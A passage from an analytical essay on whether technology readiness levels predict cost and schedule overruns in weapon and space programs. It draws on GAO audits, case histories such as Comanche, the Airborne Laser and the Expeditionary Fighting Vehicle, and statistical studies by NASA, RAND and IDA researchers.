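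Ford also screened technologies for more than readiness. Its technologists and the car team signed an agreement that set targets for cost, weight, quality and ease of manufacture as well as performance. The agreement allowed the Jaguar team to reject night vision because of its cost after about seven years of work. 3M likewise kept a fuel cell out of product development because it had not met every target, even though the company had built 15 prototypes and customers were asking for it. When technologies that pass this kind of screening come in on budget, readiness is not the only reason.

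### Problems with the comparison

The managers of BAT and Comanche knew how their programs had gone when they graded the technologies. A manager whose program is years late has some reason to remember the technology as immature rather than the management as poor. This probably had little effect on the lowest grades, because a sensor that existed only on paper would have been graded low anyway. It could matter more in the middle of the scale, where the definitions leave more room for judgment.

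The TRL 6 grade for the Hughes solar cells looks too low. Hughes had reached that level by testing prototypes on the ground in 1985. But it kept the cells in its laboratories until the materials and equipment to make them were advanced enough, then proved them on a version of its HS-601 satellite before it began developing the HS-702. A technology that has worked on a real satellite should be graded above 6. If the right grade was 8 or 9, every successful product in the table started at TRL 8 or above, and the table doesn't support the idea that TRL 6 is enough.

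A bigger problem is that both products with immature technology were military and both with mature technology were commercial, so any other difference between weapon programs and companies could produce the same pattern. For example, GAO had chosen the companies for their success. A company that delivers a late or expensive product may also lose its customers, while the Pentagon rarely abandons a weapon. Weapon programs also outlast their leaders. By the Pentagon's averages, a typical program went through four program managers, eight acquisition executives and seven Secretaries of Defense.

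The Pentagon calculated that an 11-year development program historically had cost growth of 30 percent. BAT and Comanche had run for about that long or slightly longer, but their costs grew about three times as much, so their being military programs does not fully explain the overruns.

GAO also graded the commercial technologies at the start of product development but the military ones at program launch, which typically comes several years earlier. Early cost estimates are usually less accurate than late ones, whatever the state of the technology. Ford's and Hughes's schedules also exclude the decade that each company spent on preparation.

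In *Defense Acquisition* (1999), a director of GAO's defense work told a Senate subcommittee that the troubled weapon programs still had key technologies at TRL 5 or lower when they reached the point comparable to a commercial launch. The gap in maturity was therefore real whether measured at program start or at this later point, but the gap in cost growth might have been smaller if GAO had measured it from the later point.

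Comanche is also weak evidence because immature technology was only one of many reasons for the helicopter's cost growth and delays, as GAO cautioned in a note to its table. The program had also changed its scope, funding and pace to make it affordable. GAO did not estimate how much of the 101 percent cost growth came from each cause.

Comanche is more useful when its technologies are compared with each other. The engine and rotor started at TRL 5 and added little to the overrun, while the infrared sensor and the avionics started at TRL 3 and caused major problems. The contractor struggled to get the avionics modules to work together within the size and weight limits, and the sensor's design and requirements changed several times. About ten years after launch, neither had passed TRL 5. All four technologies had the same customer and went through the same budget changes, so differences between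 companies and the military can't explain the result. The comparison is still small, and the TRL ratings came from officials who already knew the outcomes.

The product manager had doubted that the technologies would be ready in time and asked to trade away some requirements. The officials who set the requirements told GAO that they thought he was too averse to risk and that they would not take no for an answer. They also turned down a more mature infrared sensor because it was heavier. The Army had rated the technologies as only a moderate risk because it required only a laboratory project that was on schedule. The Army canceled Comanche in February 2004 without fielding it.

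### The submarine

The three weapon programs missing from the table are in some ways better evidence than the products in it, because their managers graded the technologies before anyone knew how the programs would end.

The Virginia class submarine had the most mature technology of the five programs, a new kind of periscope. A conventional periscope is a set of telescoping tubes that runs down through every deck, and its position largely dictates where the control room goes. The new one was a group of sensors on a mast, connected to the crew by cables. The Navy tested it at sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993 and made it a requirement for the Virginia class only in 1995, by which time officials put it at TRL 9. If it had failed after becoming a requirement, the Navy would have had to redesign the submarine drastically.

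The Navy was just as cautious with the weapon launcher. The rubber-based replacement it wanted failed its endurance tests, so the Navy kept the Seawolf submarine's system, even though it was slightly heavier and more expensive.

In 1999 the submarine program was within 15 percent of its estimates for development cost and schedule. The Navy commissioned the first boat in 2004 and has kept buying the class since. This record fits GAO's conclusion but doesn't strongly support it, because GAO looked at only two of the submarine's technologies and declined to predict how the others would turn out. A submarine can also stay in production despite costing much more than planned.

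### The Airborne Laser

The Airborne Laser began the way GAO would have wanted. In 1992 the Air Force set it up as a science project with eight years to build and test one demonstrator and bring the laser and beam control to TRL 6 or 7. But the project would cost about $800 million, with close to $200 million in some years, a large share of the Air Force's science budget. The project's manager thought users saw it as a scientific curiosity. In 1996 the Air Force turned it into a weapon program to secure the money, when the two key technologies were at TRL 3 and TRL 4.

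The Air Force got its funding, and the Airborne Laser's costs rose and its schedule slipped, much as its grades would suggest. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the Air Force first estimated $2.5 billion for development and planned to field the weapon in 2006. By August 2001 the estimate was $3.7 billion and the date was 2010. Via Satellite's *GAO Says Airborne Laser Costs Up Markedly* (2008) reported that a GAO director told senators that year that a five-year development had become a 13-year one. Henry Obering, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, replied that spending had been under control for several years and that the program had met its recent schedule milestones.

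GAO's explanation for the overrun in *Case Study 27* closely matches its general argument. The rush to build a prototype forced engineers to assemble components before testing all the smaller parts, so they had to redo work. The unusual hardware and complex software also took more time and money than the program had expected.

In February 2010, 14 years after the program began, the aircraft shot down a ballistic missile as it climbed, but the weapon never entered service. The government spent $5.3 billion on the program between 1996 and 2011, according to Defense Daily's *Historic ABL Program Winds Down, Aircraft Heads to Storage*. That is more than twice the original development estimate, without adjusting for inflation. The Missile Defense Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the program as a success that reached its goal, but the agency moved its laser research to a different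 aircraft and sent the 747 to a storage yard in Arizona.

### The amphibious vehicle

GAO singled out the amphibious vehicle for praise in 1999. The Marines wanted a vehicle that could cross open ocean at 20 to 25 knots, which required a compact 2,700-horsepower engine. The Office of Naval Research judged the engine technology too immature to start a program, so Marine and Navy leaders delayed the program's launch from 1991 to 1995. By then a near-prototype engine had reached the required power, at TRL 6. In early 1999 the program demonstrated an engine that also met the size and weight limits, at TRL 7. Development was running within 15 percent of its cost and schedule estimates, and the program won two Pentagon awards for its management.

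By GAO's standard, the vehicle, which the Marines renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle in 2003, was ready when it entered full development in December 2000. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) confirmed that four of its five critical technologies had been mature as early as 1995, while the fifth, a moving map display, matured later. But by 2006 total cost had risen 45 percent to $12.6 billion, the schedule had grown by four years, and the Marines had cut the required time between failures from 70 hours to 43.5. The program reset its baseline three times, and no cost increase between resets was large enough to require a report to Congress under the rules of the time.

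Most of the problems came from how the parts worked together. The vehicle's main computer failed and froze the steering in the water. The bow flap, a folding panel that helps lift the vehicle as it speeds up, bent on one prototype and cracked on another. Vibration shook the hydraulic fittings loose. GAO blamed the schedule. The program held its critical design review, which commits it to building full prototypes, a month after development began, then kept testing the earlier prototypes for another three years. It had already decided to build the next set of vehicles when those tests showed that the design needed changes.

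The worst results came in a 2006 operational test, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Marines’ Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)*. The vehicles averaged 4.5 hours between breakdowns. They completed two of 11 amphibious tests, one of ten gunnery tests and none of the three land tests. They were also about 1,900 pounds too heavy to reach the desired speed in the water. In 2007 the Marines decided to repeat the whole development phase, which pushed its end from 2003 to 2011. They had also cut the planned purchase from 1,025 vehicles to 573, at about $24 million each.

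Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in January 2011 that he would recommend canceling the vehicle, which had already cost more than $3 billion and would need another $12 billion to build. A later update to GAO's *Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) Program Faces Cost, Schedule and Performance Risks* (2010) records that the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, ordered the cancellation in February because the vehicle was unaffordable.

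### What the later histories do to the 1999 conclusion

All three programs that started with immature technology (Comanche, BAT and the Airborne Laser) ran far over their estimates. Of the two that started with mature technology, the Navy still buys one, and the Pentagon canceled the other after a long series of overruns. On this evidence, a low grade is a good warning of trouble, though a high grade gives little assurance that a program will avoid it.

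The 1999 audit concluded that mature technology puts a program "in a better position to succeed". The amphibious vehicle doesn't refute this, since a program can start from a better position and still fail. But GAO also made two stronger claims, that the levels can forecast the likely consequences of putting a technology into a product and that maturing technology early is "perhaps the most important determinant" of the product's success. The amphibious vehicle is a serious problem for both of these stronger claims.

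GAO's defense is that the vehicle passed the test of its technology but failed the later test of its design, which the Marines had rushed. Since 1998 the auditors had argued that a program needs to know three things in order: that its technology matches the requirements, that its design works, and that a factory can build it. This scheme was older than the vehicle's troubles, so GAO didn't make it up afterward as an excuse. But it means that the readiness of individual technologies covers only part of the risk.

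Gates instead blamed the "aggressive requirements list" of an 80,000-pound armored vehicle that had to skim across the ocean and then fight on land. Comanche's requirements were just as demanding, and BAT and the Airborne Laser were both meant to do things no existing weapon could. Ambitious requirements push a program toward immature technology, but they also make everything else harder, so they could cause overruns even without immature technology.

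Of the five cases, only the amphibious vehicle program had very ambitious requirements, mature technology and a known outcome, and it failed despite the mature technology. This suggests that ambitious requirements caused some of the problems that GAO had attributed to immature technology. One case isn't enough to tell how much, and the 1999 sample included no modest weapon with immature technology for comparison.

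## Yearly audits of defense and space programs

The 1999 audit had outcomes for only four products. Since 2003, GAO has tracked the technology readiness and costs of many more weapon programs in a yearly report to Congress. In the 2005 to 2008 editions, the auditors compared programs whose technology was mature at the start of development with those whose technology was not. Programs with mature technology had much lower cost growth in every edition, but there were very few of them.

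### How the auditors collect the data

In 2007 GAO reviewed 62 programs with a combined cost of over $950 billion. It picks programs based on cost, stage of development and congressional interest, not at random, and in 2008 it said that it had not chosen them to represent the Pentagon's purchases as a whole. Even so, research and development costs had grown 38 percent in the sample, close to the 40 percent across all major programs.

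Each program office fills in a questionnaire, listing its critical technologies and grading them on the readiness scale. The auditors also read test reports, requirements documents and the records of major reviews. They ask about grades that look doubtful, but they usually don't check the grades or the list. GAO acknowledged in 2005 that a detailed review might change either one. It also said that it wasn't always possible to reconstruct how mature a technology had been at a milestone many years earlier.

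The cost figures come mostly from the Selected Acquisition Reports, which the Pentagon sends to Congress. GAO compares the first full estimate of a program's cost, usually the one made at Milestone B, with the latest estimate after adjusting for inflation. Because GAO uses the first estimate, a program can't erase its cost growth by resetting its baseline. The Marines' amphibious vehicle program reset its baseline three times. Of the 43 programs that gave GAO this information in 2008, 58 percent had done so at least once. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, had done so ten times.

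GAO then judges each program at three moments, which it calls knowledge points.

| Knowledge point | When the program should reach it | What GAO looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | Start of development (Milestone B) | Every critical technology at TRL 7 |
| 2. Design | Critical design review, about halfway through development | At least 90 percent of the engineering drawings complete |
| 3. Production | Start of production | All key manufacturing processes in statistical control, so that the factory reliably makes parts within tolerance |

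The order matters because each point depends on the one before. The engineers on the imaginary Army missile can't finish drawing its nose until they know how large the seeker will be, and the factory can't decide how to make a part whose design is still changing. In 2008 GAO found that none of the 72 programs it assessed had reached all three points on time. Most were not collecting the factory data that the third point requires.

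A program reaches the first point only if all its critical technologies are mature, so one immature sensor puts the whole program in the immature group. Satellite technologies need only TRL 6 to count as mature. GAO reviews NASA's major projects in a separate yearly report.

### What the comparison found

The table shows growth in R&D cost since the first full estimate.

| Audit | Programs covered | Share with all critical technologies mature at the start of development | Cost growth, mature | Cost growth, immature |
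|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 54 | 15 percent | 9 percent | 41 percent |
| 2006 | 52 | 10 percent of 30 | 4.8 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 2007 | 62 | 16 percent of 37 | 2.6 percent | 32.3 percent |
| 2008 | 72 | 12 percent of 41 | Not given | "44 percent more" than mature programs |

The share in the third column excludes programs that had not yet started development or could not supply the data, so its base is smaller than the number of programs covered.

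Schedule delays followed the same pattern, though less consistently. In 2005 GAO reported an average delay of 7 months for mature programs and 13 months for immature ones. The gap was modest as a share of the planned schedule, 9 percent compared with 13 percent. Two years later GAO reported that mature programs were less than a month late on average and immature ones more than 20 months late.

The 2008 figure is ambiguous. GAO wrote that R&D costs had grown by "44 percent more" for immature programs than for mature ones, based on 33 programs. That could mean a gap of 44 percentage points, such as 49 percent growth against 5 percent, or growth 1.44 times as large, such as 36 percent against 25 percent. The first reading fits the earlier years better, but the report doesn't give the two growth rates needed to tell which is right.

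The mature groups were small. Ten percent of 30 programs is three, so the 4.8 percent cost growth in 2006 is based on at most three programs. The same arithmetic gives six mature programs in 2007 and five in 2008. Because the mature group doubled between 2006 and 2007, the fall in its cost growth from 4.8 to 2.6 percent is weak evidence of whether mature programs were improving.

The four audits cover many of the same programs, so they are not separate tests. A large weapon program spends many years in development and appears in successive editions. In 2007 GAO had complete cost and schedule data for 27 programs, and at least 18 of them had been in the equivalent group a year earlier. The method appendices for 2006 and 2007 describe no statistical test of whether a gap of this size could have arisen by chance.

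### How one large program can move the average

The percentages in the table for 2005 to 2007 are averages weighted by program cost, so an expensive program counts for more than a cheap one.

| Invented program | Total cost | Growth in R&D cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | $90 billion | 1 percent |
| Missile | $5 billion | 20 percent |
| Radio | $5 billion | 30 percent |

The simple average of the three growth rates is 17 percent. The weighted average is only 3.4 percent, because the fighter accounts for 90 percent of the money and hardly grew. If the fighter's growth rises to 10 percent the next year and nothing else changes, the weighted average more than triples, to 11.5 percent, while the simple average rises only to 20 percent.

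Weighting programs by cost makes sense for a committee that wants to know how much money the Pentagon is losing. It is less suited to testing whether immature technology leads to overruns, because a $5 billion missile is as useful a test case as a $90 billion fighter.

The real averages were just as lopsided. In 2006 the Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems, the Army's planned family of networked vehicles, sensors and munitions, accounted for more than half the cost of the 26 programs for which GAO had complete data. Both had begun development with immature technology, so the average for immature programs depended heavily on them. GAO reported in 2005 that the estimated R&D cost of Future Combat Systems had risen by about 51 percent in a single year during a restructuring.

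In 2007 GAO also published the simple averages in a footnote. For R&D cost, they were 7 percent for mature programs and 56 percent for immature ones. This gap is wider than the weighted one, so the weighting did not create the difference between the two groups.

Weighting made a big difference to the average growth in unit cost, which is a program's total cost divided by the number of weapons it buys. Weighted by cost, the average growth was less than 1 percent in mature programs and 30 percent in immature ones. The simple averages were 21 percent and 31 percent. At least one smaller program that started with mature technology must therefore have become much more expensive per weapon, an increase not apparent in the weighted average.

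Unit cost is a poor measure of technical problems because it also rises when the Pentagon buys fewer weapons. By 2007, the V-22's total cost had grown by about 36 percent, but the planned number of aircraft had fallen from 913 to 458, so each one cost 170 percent more. Some of that increase came from spreading development costs over half as many aircraft.

Even a cheap program can distort a weighted average if its unit cost growth is extreme. GAO left Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, out of its 2007 average for unit cost growth across all programs. Including it would have raised the average from 39 percent to 90 percent.

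The unit cost figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2006 GAO reported average growth of 57 percent across 25 programs, but only 27 percent for the immature group and less than 1 percent for the mature group. Combining the two groups can't give an average above 27 percent, so the comparison must have left out some programs with very high growth or weighted them differently.

The omitted programs are most likely older ones, because officials could not always reconstruct their starting grades. The F-22 fighter may be one of them. Its unit cost had grown by 189 percent by 2006, and GAO had noted a year earlier that it never formally assessed how mature the fighter's technology was at its 1995 design review. GAO blamed late technology and design for much of the F-22's cost growth, so leaving it out would probably have made the group with immature technology look better than it was.

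### Whether the groups were the same age

A program that has just entered development has had little time to overrun. If the programs with mature technologies were mostly new and those with immature technologies mostly old, the gap could appear even if technology maturity had no effect.

In 2006 GAO examined when R&D costs had risen in 29 programs that had finished development or reached production. The average total increase was 28.3 percent, of which 8.5 points came before the critical design review and 19.7 points after it. A program that has not yet held this review has therefore probably had less than a third of its eventual R&D cost growth.

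In the 2006 audit, 16 programs had started development but not yet held their design review, and all 16 had begun with immature technology. Any mature program must therefore have already passed its design review, while many of the immature ones had most of their growth still ahead. This biases the comparison against GAO's finding, so the real gap was probably larger than reported. The 16 included the Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems, which carried the most weight.

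### Evidence on TRL 6 and TRL 7

The audits also bear on the dispute between GAO, which wants TRL 7 at Milestone B, and the Pentagon, whose policy required TRL 6. After seeing a draft of the 2006 report, the department pointed out that its own standard was lower, and GAO redid its calculations using that standard.

If TRL 6 counts as mature, 23 percent of programs started with mature technology, compared with 10 percent under the higher standard. R&D costs grew by an average of 18.8 percent in the programs that met TRL 6, 4.8 percent in those that met the higher standard, and 34.6 percent in those that fell short of TRL 6.

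About four programs met the Pentagon's standard but not GAO's. GAO's standard groups them with the immature programs, and removing them lowers that group's average growth from 34.9 percent to 34.6 percent, so they must have overrun more on average than the programs that met neither standard. The figures therefore do not show the steady benefit from each extra readiness level that they appear to show.

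If GAO weighted both comparisons in the same way, the four programs in between had grown at least as much as the programs below TRL 6. The 18.8 percent figure combines three programs that did well with about four that did badly. On the 2006 evidence, programs benefited greatly from reaching TRL 7 but not from reaching TRL 6.

The 2007 results were more favorable to the Pentagon. GAO found that 32 percent of 37 programs met the lower standard, TRL 6, and that their average growth was 8.4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for programs that met the higher standard. Average growth in the TRL 6 group had fallen by more than half in a year, although neither the standard nor the method had changed. The group had only about a dozen programs, so adding a few is enough to change the average that much.

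The results from both years favor TRL 7, but the case for requiring it everywhere rests on about four in-between programs in one year and six in the next, probably with some overlap. That is too few to estimate how much the extra level helps, and the audits do not cover what it would have cost those programs to reach it before Milestone B.

### Three programs that started well

In 2005 GAO named three programs that had entered development with mature technology and later held their design reviews. Unit costs had risen 8.2 percent for a project to fit new engines to the C-5, a large cargo aircraft, and make it more reliable. They had risen 7.1 percent for the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), which an aircraft fires from a distance, and fallen 13.5 percent for the Tactical Tomahawk, a new version of a Navy cruise missile.

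The auditors cited JASSM as the opposite of the F-22. It had reached high levels of knowledge at the right times, and its costs and schedule had changed little. Then, in 2007, more than five years after its production decision, the missile failed all four flight tests. GAO reported that its overall reliability was below 60 percent and that the Air Force had stopped buying it until engineers could fix the problems.

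Like the amphibious vehicle, JASSM had mature technologies but proved unreliable in testing. GAO's cost comparison would have counted JASSM as a success for years, because an unreliable missile can still be on budget. The readiness of its technologies had shown that each part could do its job, but not that the assembled missile would work every time.

Two of the three programs were also upgrades to weapons already in service. Putting proven engines on an existing aircraft can go wrong in fewer ways than designing a new fighter, even if both projects begin with technology at TRL 7. Programs that start with mature technology may do well partly because they attempt less.

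GAO's definition strengthens this effect because it counts a program as mature only if all its critical technologies are mature. In 2008 GAO found that 31 percent of the 356 critical technologies in programs that had entered development were mature, but only 12 percent of the programs met this definition. A program with two critical technologies can meet it much more easily than one with a dozen, which is usually building something more complicated. The mature group is therefore partly a group of simpler projects.

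### Other reasons for overruns

GAO collected data on several rival explanations in 2008, including changes to a weapon's requirements after development had begun. Of the 46 programs that answered, 63 percent had changed their requirements. GAO found that R&D costs had grown by 72 percent at those programs and by 11 percent at the others.

This gap is at least as large as any of the gaps for technology. It would be larger if the auditors had not left out the C-130J, a transport aircraft whose growth would have raised the average for the changed programs to 210 percent. The comparison is crude because GAO counted any addition, reduction or postponement as a change, whatever its size. The overrun can also cause the change, since a program that is already over budget may cut its requirements to save money.

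Immature technology and changing requirements are also likely to occur together. Lowering a requirement is a standard response when a technology falls short, so a late sensor can lead to both a changed requirement and higher costs. Users who keep changing requirements may also push a program toward technology that isn't ready. GAO reported the two comparisons separately, so they don't show how a program with immature technology but stable requirements would have fared.

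Cost growth in individual programs can have mixed causes. SBIRS High, a set of satellites that detect missile launches, fits GAO's argument well. In 2006 GAO reported that parts of the program's technology and design had matured late, which contributed to cost growth. The Air Force had planned to buy five satellites for about $816 million each, but later planned to buy three for about $3.4 billion each.

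The C-130 Avionics Modernization Program, which was to give older transport aircraft new cockpit electronics, also started development with immature technology, but GAO attributed its problems to poor planning. The program had not properly analyzed its requirements at the start, and had underestimated the wiring, harnesses and brackets needed to install the equipment by 400 percent. The price of the main development contract rose from about $485 million to more than $2 billion. Testing each new device to TRL 7 would not necessarily have shown how much wiring an old aircraft needed.

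The Army's WIN-T program, a battlefield communications network, is harder to classify. It entered development in 2003 with three of its 12 critical technologies close to maturity and the rest further behind. In 2005 GAO found no growth in its R&D cost and no delay. Two years later the Army proposed extending development by about five years.

By GAO's reasoning, WIN-T was delayed because it started before its technology was mature, but GAO also gave two other reasons. The Future Combat Systems program needed smaller and lighter network equipment that used less power, which had not been part of WIN-T's original requirements. The Army also wanted money for the wars it was fighting, and proposed taking $655 million out of WIN-T. The immature technology may have made these problems worse, but an audit that recorded only a delay in an immature program would omit most of the explanation.

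GAO's 2007 report is inconsistent about cause. In the foreword, David Walker, the head of GAO, called the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable". The appendix on methods is more careful, explaining that the Pentagon does detailed analyses that try to tie particular cost changes to their causes, and that GAO's comparison does not. Elsewhere, the report says that a gap in knowledge indicates higher risk but does not guarantee problems.

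Across several editions of the audits and with different ways of averaging, programs that began with immature technology had much higher growth in R&D cost. This association can serve as a warning sign for an official at Milestone B, even if its cause is unclear. It doesn't show whether holding a program back until TRL 7 would save money, because an overambitious program may be just as overambitious after the delay. Separating the effects of immature technology and overambition requires comparing programs of similar size and type, which other researchers have tried to do with regressions.

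The Pentagon's 2003 policy directed programs to mature their technology before development. A sharp rise in compliance would have let GAO see whether overruns fell, but the share of programs starting with mature technology was 15 percent in the 2005 audit and 12 percent in the 2008 audit. GAO also found that average growth in R&D cost across all major programs had risen from 27 percent for the programs of fiscal 2000 to 40 percent for those of fiscal 2007. Because practice did not change with the policy, these years don't show whether it would have worked.

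## Statistical studies of readiness, cost and schedule

GAO's auditors divided programs into two groups and compared their averages. Other researchers have used similar data, and NASA's, to measure how closely readiness tracks cost and delay and to look for other explanations. They have repeatedly linked immature technology to late programs. Their evidence that it raises costs is much weaker, which is surprising because GAO's audits had shown the cost gap more consistently than the schedule gap.

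### Delays in 28 NASA programs

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared the actual durations of 28 NASA programs with NASA's original estimates. It expressed each delay as a percentage of the original estimate, so a program planned for 50 months that took 75 had slipped by 50 percent.

The researchers gave each program a single readiness level by averaging the levels of its parts, weighted by cost, and rounding down. A program that averaged 4.62 counted as TRL 4, because they reasoned that the least mature of the costly parts delay everything else. Rounding down is crude, since a program at 4.9 is closer to one at 5.0 than to one at 4.0, but it sorted the programs into five groups, from TRL 4 to TRL 8. The researchers then drew one curve through the groups' average delays and another through their longest delays.

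| TRL at the start | Average delay observed | Average delay on the curve | Longest delay on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 percent | 88 percent | 209 percent |
| 5 | 57 percent | 50 percent | 118 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent | 29 percent | 67 percent |
| 7 | 19 percent | 16 percent | 38 percent |
| 8 | 7 percent | 9 percent | 21 percent |

The formula for the average is

delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

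where e is about 2.718. At TRL 4 the exponent is −2.24, which makes the second factor about 0.106 and the delay 0.88, or 88 percent. At TRL 7 the exponent is −3.92 and the delay comes to 16 percent. A program with a five-year schedule would therefore take almost nine and a half years if it started at TRL 4, and a little under six if it started at TRL 7.

On the curve, each extra level cuts the delay by about 43 percent, so the early levels save the most time. The researchers chose a curve with that property in advance, and the observed averages are less smooth. Most of the improvement came between TRL 5 and TRL 6, and there was almost none between TRL 6 and TRL 7. This does not fit well with GAO's preference for TRL 7, at least for spacecraft, where GAO already accepts TRL 6. However, there were only about six programs at each level, so one unusually late program could change an average substantially.

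The small groups also affect how well the curve seems to fit. Its R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, is 94 percent, but the researchers fitted it to five averages, which hide the differences between programs at the same level. If one program at TRL 4 finished on time and another slipped by 156 percent, a curve through their average of 78 percent would seem to fit very well but be badly wrong about both. The real programs varied about this much. At every level at least one program finished almost exactly on its original schedule, even at TRL 4, where the longest delay on the curve more than triples the planned time.

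Dubos and colleagues wanted managers to use the curves to set a schedule margin, the extra time added to an estimate. They calculated that a program at TRL 6 needs a margin of 43 percent to have an 80 percent chance of finishing within it. This is the average delay of 29 percent plus 0.84 standard deviations. They estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of the range from shortest to longest delay, or about 17 percentage points.

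Estimating the standard deviation as a quarter of the range suits larger samples. In a sample of six from a normal distribution, the range averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. That would put the standard deviation near 26 points and the margin at about 51 percent. The normal distribution was an assumption, because there were too few programs to show the actual distribution.

The researchers didn't control for anything except readiness. They suggested that a system's complexity and its manager's experience might explain some of the spread, and left those factors for later work. After a version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2008, Edmund Conrow discussed its claims about schedule risk and probability distributions in a published comment, *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011). He then helped extend the research to weapons.

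### Weapon programs and the missing link to cost

Daniel Katz, a doctoral student at George Washington University, and two colleagues first applied the NASA method to weapons. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, started with the systems in GAO's yearly audits and excluded ships and systems with incomplete records. From the remaining 54, they chose 32: eight from each of the three military departments and eight joint programs. The sample included the Joint Strike Fighter, the JASSM missile and the Tactical Tomahawk.

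Their early curves linked immature technology to delay and growth in unit cost. The R² for cost growth between program start and the design review was 0.991. Weapon programs are not that predictable, and the most likely explanation for the close fit is again that the researchers grouped the programs by maturity before fitting a curve.

A later study did not find the same link to cost. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani, Conrow and colleagues (2015) studied changes in cost and schedule during engineering and manufacturing development. They found that meeting GAO's TRL 7 standard for technology affected the schedule but not the cost, while meeting its standard for completed design drawings reduced changes in both.

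Katz's dissertation of the same name also reports a lack of evidence that the Pentagon's maturity guidance, which sets a lower bar of TRL 6, affected cost or schedule. This work therefore supports TRL 7 over TRL 6, which agrees with GAO's audits but not with the NASA data.

The lack of evidence for an effect on cost does not show that there is no effect. Only a few dozen weapon programs had usable records, and in a sample that small a few very large overruns can hide a moderate difference. Part of technology's effect may also be attributed to design maturity. For example, an immature seeker that delays a missile's drawings may appear in the cost figures as an unfinished design.

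Still, *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*, another George Washington dissertation, gives the same account of the literature. It states that earlier research had demonstrated a correlation between a system's overall technology maturity and schedule, but that no one had shown a statistically significant correlation with cost growth.

Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, combined GAO's audits with the yearly reports of the Pentagon's operational testing office for 2007 to 2017, which gave them 151 observations of 48 programs. Because public documents rarely give readiness levels, they inferred a level from the tests and reviews that a program had completed. A program that had passed Milestone C, for example, counted as TRL 8.

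They then used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ranked outcomes, to see which program features were associated with a higher or lower level. After controlling for planned development time, time since the program began and whether testers had found integration problems, they found that programs with longer delays had less mature technology (odds ratio 8.97, 95 percent confidence interval 2.40 to 33.55).

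If delay was recorded as a fraction of the original schedule, as seems likely, a program that took twice as long as planned had about nine times the odds of being at a lower level as one that finished on time, and a program with a 25 percent delay had about 1.7 times the odds. The interval excludes the possibility of no relationship, but it is too wide to show whether the relationship is modest or huge.

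Kamp and Malalla graded programs by the tests and milestones they had reached, so a program that was late for any reason, including a budget cut, would tend to get a lower grade. Some of the link they found between immaturity and delay therefore comes from the grading method. Their data can support their recommendation to treat missed schedules as a sign of immaturity, but can't show that the immaturity came before the delays. They also left out canceled programs, some of which probably had the least mature technology.

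A 2014 study by Bailey and colleagues found that the engineering work underlying a technology readiness assessment predicted a program's quality and performance, while the assessment itself did not. An assessment can still be worth doing if it prompts that work, but the paperwork alone seems to have little value.

### How analysts divide up the blame

*Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Bolten et al., 2008), a study from the nonprofit research organization RAND, starts with cost overruns and traces their causes, rather than asking whether immature programs overrun. It covers 35 major programs similar to those the Air Force manages, which were well advanced but not all complete. The researchers sorted the cost changes in each program's reports to Congress into errors in estimating and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters and a miscellaneous group.

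Decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth. The largest were changes in the number of weapons (22 percent), additions to the requirements (13 percent) and changes to the schedule (9 percent). Errors in cost estimates, at 10 percent, were the only large item among the errors. RAND's summary is unclear about whether these figures are shares of the growth or points of growth over the baseline. Either way, technology is not among the large items.

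A different breakdown attributes most cost growth to the original estimates. David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that serves the Pentagon, examined 45 completed programs in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2018). The programs had passed Milestone B between fiscal 1987 and 2002. Their cost per weapon grew by an average of 37 percent, based on what each weapon would have cost if the Pentagon had bought the planned number.

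To divide up that figure, he used a database in which Pentagon analysts had separated deliberate changes in a weapon's capability from what they called mistakes. He attributed about 12 points to the deliberate changes and 25 to mistakes. He estimated that management failures and outside events explained at most 4 of those 25 points, which left about 21, more than half the total, for unrealistic cost estimates and other errors already in the baseline at Milestone B.

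The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. RAND counted an increase in the number of weapons as cost growth, while McNicol's adjustment removes it. All of McNicol's 45 programs also started while money was tight, when the services had the most reason to promise a low price. Even so, the difference shows how much the results depend on who does the sorting.

Suppose the Army budgets $20,000 for each of the imaginary missile's seekers while it has only a bench model, and the finished seekers cost $35,000 each. GAO would attribute the overrun to immature technology, RAND to an error in the cost estimate, and McNicol to an unrealistic baseline, and all three would be right. If the Army then stretched production over more years to make the annual cost manageable, RAND would record the extra cost as a schedule decision, with no mention of the seeker.

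The breakdowns don't refute GAO's argument, because immature technology can cause a bad estimate or a late change of plan. But they give it little support, because an official can also set a low price for a weapon with thoroughly proven parts.

Reviews of the worst overruns have the same difficulty. Since 2009 Congress has required the Pentagon to look for the root cause whenever a major program's cost per weapon passes a critical threshold. Reviewers call an unrealistic starting baseline an "error of inception", but they have rarely established why it was approved. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2012) quote a 2010 study of programs that breached the cost limits. The study found the strongest relationships with a program's total size, changes in quantity and changes in estimates. Technology is again not among these factors, though it could be one reason the estimates changed.

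When a program starts from a low estimate, its cost growth overstates the money wasted. McNicol compares this to contracting for a Cadillac with a budget for a Chevrolet. The Cadillac would have cost much the same if the Pentagon had budgeted for it honestly. The low estimate adds the cost of rearranging other programs once the actual cost becomes clear. The only published attempt to calculate this added cost put it at 2 to 8 percent of the baseline, though McNicol cites later work suggesting that the upper end could be higher. If immature technology causes overruns mainly by allowing optimistic estimates, a stricter readiness rule would make budgets more accurate but save less money than the gap in GAO's audits implies.

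### Rules and budgets since 1965

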